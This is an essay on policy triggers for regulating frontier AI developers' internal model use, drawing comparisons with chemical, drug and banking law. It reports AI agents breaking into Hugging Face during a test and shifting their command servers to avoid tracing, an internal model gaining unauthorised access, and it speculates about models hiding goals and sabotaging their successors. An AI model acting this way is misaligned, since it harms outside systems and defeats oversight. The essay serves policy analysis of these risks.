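Hugging Face reported the break-in to the police before it knew who was responsible. The scientists who sampled the Cape Fear River also found the contamination before its source, but they could look upstream for a chemical plant. A network attack is harder to trace. The agents in this one moved the computers that coordinated it from one online service to another.

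Y-12 is a better guide to in-house AI research that touches nobody else's systems. The public learned how much mercury the plant had lost only when the government released its own figures. Medical tests are a poor comparison for such research because every result leaves the laboratory. Patients can have their blood tested again elsewhere, which is how researchers showed that Theranos reported more abnormal results than its competitors.

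Outsiders probably know about only a small share of AI incidents. METR's public count was 44, but MacCarthy and Beier cite an Axios report that companies were investigating tens of thousands. The two counts probably use different definitions of an incident, so the difference between them is not a precise estimate of how many incidents outsiders don't know about.

Developers can miss incidents too. An OpenAI employee told Booth that models under evaluation run on a separate system that the company does not monitor by default. In April, Anthropic disclosed that an internal version of Mythos had gained unauthorised access. The company realised this only after the model emailed a researcher.

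### When a model helps build its successor

A model that writes training code for the next model does useful work for the company and is also part of a research project. Kwon and Casper point out that staff may move gradually from trying out such a model to relying on it, with no single moment when deployment begins. Chemical law has the same difficulty when a trial run in a production vessel both tests a compound and cleans the vessel.

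Unlike the chemical example, the LLRICE601 case involved a research product that affected later products. Nobody sold this trial rice, but it got into the breeding stock of a commercial variety. A flaw in an in-house AI model could similarly reach customers through a later model that the in-house model helped to build. The rice entered the breeding stock by accident, whereas AI developers deliberately use in-house models to build new ones.

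The distinction is easier to draw for drug trials than for AI. The FDA can wait for the first human dose, a clear event that usually comes after years of laboratory work. There is no equivalent step when a company gives a model a few more tools or lets a few more teams use it.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a company could continue training a new version of a model and testing its safety, but could not use it for anything else until a waiting period had passed. This separates training and testing from other uses fairly clearly, but the Hugging Face break-in happened during testing, so such a rule would also need to control how companies contain their tests.

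### A handful of firms in a race

METR's study of in-house models covered four companies, whereas FDA's rule on laboratory tests would have affected more than a thousand laboratories. Arguments about the cost of registering so many small organisations, or the staff needed to inspect them, are therefore much weaker for frontier AI. That could change if training a powerful model becomes much cheaper.

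The weapons complex had few operators too, and the government knew who they all were. Its motive is also the closest match to that of AI developers. Y-12's managers tolerated heavy losses of mercury because they were racing the Soviet Union. MacCarthy and Beier describe AI developers as in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would be safer if all slowed down but fears permanent defeat if it slows down alone. They trace this to 2015, when Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if someone was going to build such AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. OpenAI was founded later that year.

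The comparison with the weapons complex does not hold when it comes to who was in charge. The government owned the weapons programme and could have ordered it to slow down. AI companies answer to investors and compete with one another, so each has less control over the pace of development.

### Whether the harm can be undone

Companies can repair most of the known damage from the July break-in. They can replace stolen passwords and rebuild servers, and OpenAI shut down the research model. Knight Capital is a fair comparison, because its software did great damage in 45 minutes but stopped when staff switched it off. The private data that agents copied into public repositories is harder to deal with, because anyone may have downloaded it.

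A stolen or escaped model would be more like the rice, which spread after its developer had abandoned it. Whoever had a copy could make more, and the developer could not recall them. But running a model takes a lot of computing power, so the owners of data centres could stop some copies, an advantage farmers did not have. Nobody has reported that OpenAI's agents copied the research model itself out of the company.

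Mercury and PFAS are poor guides to how quickly AI can cause harm. These chemicals accumulated over decades, and a regulator who arrived ten years late could still prevent much of the harm. In July, the agents got into Hugging Face within days of reaching the internet.

### Years to close a gap, months between models

The gap in the table that closed fastest took six years to close, which is longer than the time since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Even the nine months that Congress took after the anthrax letters would be slow by the standards of AI development. OpenAI had only about nine weeks between the first warning and the July break-in.

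Outsiders judge AI mainly by the public models, which tend to be less capable than the internal ones. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton used a METR chart to compare Anthropic's internal and public models between late February and late September 2026. On average, the internal models scored about five points higher on a capability index.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the gap in ability between developers' internal and released models to grow. If progress speeds up, the same delay before release will produce a larger gap. He also thinks the delay will lengthen, because preparing a model for customers takes effort that a company could spend on research. He infers this from developers' incentives, but they also have an incentive to release good models promptly, because sales help pay for their computers.

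Laboratory-developed tests are the closest parallel to AI in how an exemption can become outdated. FDA exempted the tests when they were a sideline for hospitals, and kept the exemption after large companies had turned them into a national business. But that change took decades, which gave FDA time to draft and withdraw several policies.

Legislatures can sometimes act faster than the table suggests. California's SB 53 took effect about three months after the governor signed it. But legislatures can also knowingly leave a gap. After the July break-in, Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, said publicly that the version the legislature passed would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident. He said the governor signed a weaker version after lobbying by OpenAI and others.

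*The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) reported in November that new members of Congress wanted heavy regulation but would have to overcome a presidential veto. No AI incident has yet put pressure on Congress comparable to that from the anthrax letters, which killed five people.

### "Developers bear the risk themselves"

A company that uses its own technology has good reason to be careful. OpenAI's agents attacked OpenAI's systems as well as other people's, and Knight's own software cost it hundreds of millions of dollars.

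But a company's self-interest does not protect outsiders, as the officials who reviewed LTCM pointed out. The race between AI developers weakens even a company's caution about risks to itself, since it may accept them to avoid falling behind. Self-interest can also fail to prevent an accident, as it did at Knight.

A related argument is that employees are safer users than the public. Kwon and Casper note that companies accept weaker safeguards in-house partly because they know who is using the model. This makes sense for misuse, as few employees will ask for help with a cyberattack on a stranger. Patel answers that if a company's monitoring cannot catch a model helping a criminal, it cannot be trusted to catch agents sabotaging the next model. He is right about monitoring, but a model can be too dangerous for the public simply because some people are criminals. However, knowing who the users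 are does not stop a model from misbehaving without being asked, as happened in July.

### "Existing law already applies"

Some people who oppose new rules think courts and prosecutors can deal with the problem. *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have* (Chisholm, 2026) makes the general case. *Even After an AI Cyberattack* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive thinks existing cyber laws are probably sufficient. His opinion deserves weight because his company was the victim, but the company also hosts AI models, so any new rules would affect it. The White House also prefers lawsuits to regulation, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026).

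The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, may not fit break-ins by AI agents. Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that it assumes a human intended the break-in. Prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, but nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Leonard Bailey, former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, that he would not look to the statute as it stands.

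Others disagree with Bailey. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that the reports on the incident would read like an indictment with a confession if "OpenAI employee" replaced "AI agent". The lawyer Elimu Kajunju argues that only the first company to suffer such an incident could say it did not know what its agents might do. But knowing that agents sometimes break into systems is different from knowing about a particular break-in while it is happening, so Bailey seems to have the better reading of the current law.

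Civil claims do not always require proof of intent. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that a public-interest law nonprofit has sued OpenAI in California, alleging that the company failed to rein in agents it knew were out of control. The case could show how much OpenAI's warnings in May and June matter in court. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic tells investors liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2026) argues that lawsuits could restrain developers, but only after three changes to the law.

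The historical cases give this objection some support. North Carolina used ordinary water law against Chemours, and federal agents raided Rocky Flats over waste and water offences. But authorities applied these laws only after someone had found the pollution, which by then had gone on for years. Australia's Medicare agency did not know about a breach for twelve weeks, and could not have sued over it during that time. Damages are also limited by what a company can pay. The proposed penalty for Chemours already reflects its ability to pay, and an AI catastrophe could cost far more than any developer owns.

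### "Research exemptions have paid off"

Recombinant DNA is a strong example for those who favour light regulation, because an industry that Congress left alone produced human insulin and much else. The delay to Covid-19 tests in February 2020 shows the harm that stricter regulation can do. Londono likewise calls for light AI rules that address the main concerns without sacrificing innovation.

Research also flourished under rules, so it is hard to say how much of the benefit came from the exemptions. Cambridge became a centre of biotechnology under an ordinance that covered private companies. European chemical firms can experiment for years without registering a substance, but they have to notify an agency. These examples suggest that informing an official hinders research much less than waiting for permission.

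In AI, the objection is strongest for safety research. Developers remove a model's safeguards to find out what it can do, and a burdensome rule might lead them to run fewer of these tests. The public would then know less about dangerous models, and customers might be the first to discover what those models can do.

### "Software is not a pathogen or a reactor"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer the best-known version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and reject treating it as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. They argue that drastic controls designed for a runaway superintelligence could do more harm than good. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), written after the summer's incidents, Kapoor and Narayanan looked for a position between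 cybersecurity specialists and people who see a crisis in how developers control AI's goals.

Other sceptics blame the people involved. Klonick's *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026) argues that self-serving hype about rogue AI steers regulators towards the wrong fixes. Anirudh Dinesh's *The Halitosis of Our Times* (Reboot Democracy, 2026) describes the incident as a chain of poor human decisions and argues that people should treat AI as engineering.

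Software differs from a pathogen in ways that matter. It does no direct physical damage, its developer can usually switch it off, and the same model may be used for office work and for hacking tests. A list of dangerous models based on the select agent list would soon be out of date, and a model's risk depends heavily on its tools and network access.

AI still needs outside oversight even if it is treated as engineering. Poor human decisions also caused the NIST reactor accident and Knight's losses, and both organisations worked under rules meant to catch such mistakes. The need to check barriers, alarms and the response to warnings carries over from those cases to AI, whether the agents in July were rogue or badly supervised.

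## What could replace release as the trigger for AI rules, and at what cost?

Suppose a developer finishes training a powerful model on 1 January 2027. On 1 February its staff start using the model for everyday work, including research on its successor. On 15 March, during a test, agents running on the model break into another company's systems, and the developer notices a week later. The developer releases the model on 1 June, or decides never to release it.

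The table shows when a regulator would first learn of this model under different triggers. A trigger only starts a duty, so the last column holds only if the law also gives the regulator the powers it needs.

| Trigger | When the regulator first learns of the model | What it could do then |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Shortly before 1 June, or never | Examine the public version, after four months of in-house use |
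| Training above a set size | Before 1 January | Check security and safety plans before staff use the model |
| In-house use | By 1 February | Read the developer's risk assessment and object |
| Measured capability | Whenever tests show a dangerous ability, perhaps in January, perhaps months later | Demand safeguards to match the ability |
| Size of the company | At the next report or inspection | Ask about any model the company has |
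| Serious incident, including in tests | 25 March, with a 72-hour deadline | Investigate and warn the victim |
| Use of AI to build AI | Mid-February, with fortnightly reports | See how far research depends on the model |

A law can combine several of these. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), outlines federal legislation that does so. Its five elements are risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a slower pace of development overall.

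### Registering a model during training

American chemical law requires a firm to give notice before it makes a new substance. An AI equivalent would require a developer to register a model once its training passed a set amount of computing, much as the EU already does for models covered by its AI Act. Registration would cover even a model that nobody uses. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that just storing a powerful model can be an unacceptable risk, because someone might steal it. METR also wants developers to get better at forecasting a model's abilities before they train it.

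The amount of computing used to train a model is an imperfect proxy for its danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. It could beat many frontier models at programming but almost certainly fell below the usual threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Such models also do better when they have longer to work on each answer, and that extra computing doesn't count towards the training total.

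A developer that wanted to avoid registering could stop just below the threshold or run many smaller models together. It could also dispute which computing counts towards the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include computing used to generate training data or to repeat part of a failed run. Two states with the same threshold could answer differently, so a developer might have to register a model in one but not the other.

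Filing the form would be a small burden for a developer, though the agency would have to keep it confidential because rivals would like to know when a new model is coming. The agency would have the larger burden. A fixed threshold covers a growing number of ordinary models as computing gets cheaper, so the agency would need staff who understood training well enough to keep revising it.

### Duties when staff start using a model

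The FDA's rule on drug trials applies at the first human dose, and a similar AI rule could apply when staff first use a model for work. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, written by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposes a version of this. Whenever a developer deployed a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, it would write a report arguing that the model was safe to use. The report could generally focus on the most capable or riskiest in-house model. Information about threats from the developer's own employees would go mainly to regulators, in confidence.

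Amodei's outline would add a power to refuse, according to passages quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). A company would have to assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or deploying one internally, and the government could block the training or in-house use if it posed an unacceptable risk to the public. In the example, an official could stop the model on 1 February, six weeks before the break-in.

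A developer could delay the duty by describing early use as testing, or by giving the model to one team at a time so that no single day counted as the start. Kwon and Casper point out that in-house models can also fork. A company might assess one model and then train several variants of it for different jobs, each drifting further from the version it assessed.

A numerical threshold would be clearer than California's undefined "extensively", but its coverage would depend on what it measures. A threshold of 100 employees would have missed OpenAI's research model, whereas one based on computing time would have been more likely to cover it.

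Developers who only had to file a report would mainly lose staff time. A rule that required approval would slow research, perhaps by more than the official review period, because AI developers might over-prepare, as the FDA believes drug companies do.

### Duties that depend on what a model can do

The European rules on modified microbes require more of users as the risk of the work rises. AI law could likewise apply its strictest duties once tests showed that a model could, for example, find unknown flaws in software or do most of an AI researcher's job. Those duties would then apply to dangerous models and not to harmless ones, whatever their size.

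A capability trigger is difficult to apply because developers run most of the tests. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that it would give developers a reason not to investigate dangerous properties, even though the public relies on developers for much of what it knows about them. A company that investigates may still disagree with outsiders about the result. Anthropic and Cotra, for example, disagreed over whether Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for AI-accelerated research.

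Amodei proposes that government agencies, or organisations they license, also test frontier models. That would make it harder for a developer to avoid the trigger by not testing, but the agencies would need scarce expertise. In *Trust but Verify*, a report on putting SB 53 into practice, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) conclude that California must strengthen its capacity to evaluate models.

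The most ambitious proposal of this kind would limit risk directly. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest that independent assessors could hold each company to, for example, less than a 1 per cent chance per month of causing an existential catastrophe (human extinction or something comparably bad). They call this their best guess at the ideal system, but accept that such estimates are subjective, which makes the system vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government. A company and its regulator could look at the same tests and reach estimates that differ by a factor of ten. DuPont's scientists and EPA's reviewer disagreed in this way over GenX, by a factor of a hundred.

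### Regulating the company

Entity-based regulation applies to a company and its conduct as a whole. Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend it for frontier AI because it suits industries whose products change quickly, and they cite American banking and insurance. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They give the figure only as an illustration and leave open what duties these developers should have.

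Those duties could cover risks that no test of a model would reveal, such as poorly protected research secrets or a failure to vet employees who might sabotage safety systems. The trigger would also be easier for legislators to keep up to date, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models, and it would exclude startups.

A developer might try to avoid the rules by moving research into a separate company that spent less than the limit, so the law would have to count related companies' spending together. Even then, the law would not cover a small firm that found a much cheaper way to train a dangerous model.

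A regulator can also supervise a company without knowing about all its models. In the example, it would have supervised the developer long before January, but might not hear of the new model until it asked. Credit Suisse's supervisors were in a similar position with Archegos, because they oversaw the bank but did not stop its largest bet.

Outsiders working inside the company could shorten the delay. Kwon and Casper note that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at nuclear facilities. Amodei wants all frontier developers to give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, and writes that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. An evaluator on site could learn of the example model while it was still in training. However, this access would expose trade secrets, which companies will resist, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's study showed.

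Some opponents of all these triggers would regulate only how people use AI. As Ball and Ramakrishnan summarise this view, developers should be free to experiment without licences and technical standards. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that rules on use can burden far more people. Under a 2025 Texas bill, a small business that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment because an algorithm helped decide who saw the advertisement. Users also have little ability to find a fault that arose in training. This reply is weaker for in-house use, where the user is the developer and can examine the training.

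### Reports of incidents during testing

Drug companies must report certain unexpected reactions in a trial within seven days, long before the drug goes on sale. A similar duty on AI developers would have to cover tests explicitly, since the Hugging Face break-in happened during one. It would also need a lower reporting threshold than California's. For example, it could cover any unauthorised access to another organisation's systems.

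In the example, the developer notices the break-in on 22 March. A 72-hour deadline would require it to tell a regulator by 25 March, and a 15-day deadline by 6 April. If the regulator passed the warning on, either would have been faster than the twelve weeks that Australia's Medicare agency waited.

A company could avoid reporting by monitoring its agents poorly, or by judging that what it found was not serious, as DuPont did with PFOA. The duty could therefore penalise developers that search their records thoroughly, unless regulators also checked the monitoring. A broad definition would produce many reports, and Singer and colleagues treat sorting them as one of the main decisions California faces. Incident reports also don't cover models that have not yet gone wrong, so they cannot replace an earlier notice.

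### Disclosing how AI builds AI

European chemical firms already have to notify an agency of certain research on unregistered substances. In October 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that AI companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes in detail what one such disclosure might contain. The company would log all its computing, including which model ran, who started the job and what data it used. It would then classify the work and publish a breakdown, perhaps every two weeks. In an invented example, 64 per cent of the computing goes to research on more capable models and 19 per cent to serving customers. The company would also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects from the remaining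 research, so readers could see whether it had labelled them honestly. An outside auditor would check the figures.

Such frequent reports would be more up to date than LTCM's annual filings. But a developer could still mislabel research, or run it on computers outside the audit. Dean and Larsen argue that extra checks could keep the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried to cheat. Nobody has tested that estimate on a company with a strong motive to hide its research.

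Publishing the breakdown would show rivals how much a company was investing in its next model. A confidential version would prevent this, but outsiders would have to trust the regulator to notice a change.

### Making companies wait

The proposals so far would mostly give a regulator information. A waiting period would also prevent developers from using a new model to speed up research until a set time has passed. Chemical law has long had such a period, requiring firms to wait 90 days after giving notice before their first production run.

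In Amodei's version, which Lifland quotes, a company could not use a significantly more capable frontier model to help improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days. It could use the model for other work in the meantime, such as customer support. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the delay could grow.

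Anna Wang would ban all in-house use except safety testing. For each saved version of a model, the developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights, and wait a fixed number of days. The wait would start at ten days and might rise to 90, because problems such as agents working together in large groups take longer to appear in more capable models. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early, for instance to counter a model that was already causing damage.

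Wang argues that if the wait also blocked training, developers would have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. Better training methods would also accumulate during the pause and might then produce a larger jump in ability.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposed a much longer delay. Lifland and colleagues would make companies wait some months, perhaps nine, after a model finishes training before using it for AI research. They want to slow AI progress and postpone the point at which a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to its own ends.

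Dwarkesh Patel accepts Amodei's waiting period but would start it at public release. Patel's amendment would bar a model from helping build its successor until the public had been using it for at least 90 days. Brinton's simpler rule would let developers use only publicly released models for their own research.

For the example model, the proposals give very different dates:

| Proposal | Earliest use in building a successor, if released on 1 June | If never released |
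|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's experiment (14 days) | 15 January | 15 January |
| Amodei (60 to 90 days) | 2 March to 1 April | 2 March to 1 April |
| Wang (10 to 90 days, if the developer files on 1 January) | 11 January to 1 April | 11 January to 1 April |
| AI Futures Project (nine months) | 1 October | 1 October |
| Brinton (release first) | 1 June | Never |
| Patel (90 days after release) | 30 August | Never |

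Neither Anthropic's 14-day wait nor Wang's shortest period would change anything here, because staff do not start using the model until February. Both would matter more at a company that started using new models immediately.

Amodei's rule and the nine-month lag require someone to decide which uses count as AI research. This can be hard to judge. For example, an engineer who asks a model to speed up a data-processing program may be using it to develop the next model or to do work for the accounts department. Wang's rule avoids most of these decisions by blocking nearly all uses, but it also keeps the model from staff whose work has nothing to do with research. A company might then stretch the meaning of "safety testing".

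Developers could also release improvements in small steps, none of them "significantly" better than the last. Wang proposes comparing each version with the last model that completed its wait, so that small gains add up, and penalising developers that wrongly say a model is not covered.

### How much time a wait would buy

Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate the effect of a 60-to-90-day wait from January 2027. In the median estimates, this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if the company kept to it throughout, would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively. The ranges around these medians are wide, and Lifland generously assumed that the longer wait would apply to every small improvement.

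Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, looked at superintelligence instead and found that a 60-day wait would delay it by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers keep using the last model that finished its wait, which is only slightly behind. They contrast these delays with the extra year or two that Amodei discussed in an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Gould and Bostock's results do not independently confirm Lifland's, since both come from the same forecasting model.

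Some critics think the approach is too timid. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude could lead to extremely powerful AI. A 14-day wait for each generation would total 84 days, and Häggström would rather companies stopped.

A limit on computing might allow more time. Larsen and Dean (2026), in their summary of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that holding research on more capable models to 15 per cent of a company's computing from January 2027 would delay a runaway acceleration of AI research by about a year. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), Lifland rates such caps as about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and would ideally use both. A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period has more effect later,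 when research depends more on the newest model.

Besides causing delay, a waiting period would give testers time to find faults before a model began writing the code for its successor. How much they found would depend on whether testing was mandatory. Until 2016, a chemical firm could start production when its 90 days ran out even if EPA had reached no conclusion, and the wait in Wang's preferred rule likewise ends on a set date whether or not the results are satisfactory. Amodei's outline pairs the wait with mandatory testing and a government power to refuse, which makes it stronger than a wait of the same length would be on its own.

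### Does early release make the public safer?

The sharpest disagreement is over whether a company should release a model to the public before or after relying on it for research. Patel argues that building a successor is the most dangerous use of a model, so a company that does not trust a model with customers should not trust it with research. AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, describes early release as taking the lower-stakes risk first. Release would also let outside researchers study the model's faults, and would show voters and governments how far AI had come.

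*Beware delaying public deployment*, a July 2026 essay on a companion blog of the AI Futures Project, gives a fuller version of the argument. If a model with hidden, harmful goals automates AI research, it may pass those goals to a more capable successor. That successor might be able to appear safe in tests or outmanoeuvre people who wanted to hold it back, so a check before public release could come too late. The essay criticises Anthropic for keeping Claude Mythos from the public for more than four months after staff got access on 24 February. It recommends delaying release only if the company also delays development and in-house use.

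On this view, a release trigger can do harm. If a company can avoid duties under SB 53 or the EU AI Act by keeping a model in-house, it has a reason to do so, which widens the gap between what it has and what the public knows. The essay argues that liability for damage creates the same incentive, because in-house use does not harm outsiders directly. The Hugging Face break-in has since undermined that part of the argument.

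The main argument against early release is the risk of misuse. Once a model is public, criminals can keep trying to get past its safeguards, and its help with a biological weapon could cause irreversible damage. *Beware delaying public deployment* accepts that holding back the first such models probably makes people safer in the short term. It expects the balance to shift over several years because release also helps defenders prepare, though its author is far from confident. Competitors could also use a released model in their own research or train their models on its answers. Patel suggests that public versions could refuse advanced AI research, and says companies should take the time to build safeguards against weapons and cyberattacks.

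However, his rule would penalise them for taking that time. If the company in the example brought its release forward from 1 June to 1 March, it could start using the model for research on 30 May instead of 30 August. In a race, gaining three months would be a strong incentive to cut testing short. Amodei's and Wang's rules create no such incentive, because their timing does not depend on release.

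A public trial may also reveal little about how a model behaves in-house without the public product's protections. OpenAI's own experiments suggested that those protections make agents far less likely to break into other systems, so the public version could run for ninety days without incident even if the unprotected version would not. A regulator could require the company to keep the protections on during research, which would make the trial more informative but might make the model less useful to researchers.

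Testing before release looks safer in the short run if the risk is misuse. If the risk is that a model may corrupt its successor, the important step is to check it before using it for research, whether or not the public has it. A company could do both by testing the model first, then releasing it, and only then using it for research, but these delays would not have prevented the July break-in, which happened during testing.

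### Rivals abroad and rules at home

Amodei rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The same objection applies to any national rule that slows research, and it is stronger against a nine-month lag than against a reporting requirement. Registration and incident reporting should reduce a country's lead only slightly, as long as the regulator keeps the information it receives confidential.

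*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the United States could slow down without giving up its main advantage over China, which is having about nine times as much AI computing rather than a few months' lead in research. More computing lets a country run more automated researchers and use more AI across its economy. Parrack also says this could fail if China pooled its computing when American companies could not, if export controls on chips broke down, or if the United States lost its lead by accident.

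Lifland and colleagues add that slower American progress would slow China too, since Chinese companies would have weaker models to copy and less to steal. Lifland still thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. For that reason, he thinks it would require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research first, negotiate during the pause, and resume slowly if the talks failed.

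Within the United States, companies may object to meeting a different trigger in every state. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei wants a federal law that sets a minimum and lets states go further in most areas. Amodei also thinks companies that follow the rules should still be liable if they fail to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz agrees on both points but considers Anthropic's own safety standards badly inadequate. A federal minimum would stop a developer from escaping every duty by moving its research to a state that imposes none, but it would not end the differences between states that worry Ball and Ramakrishnan.
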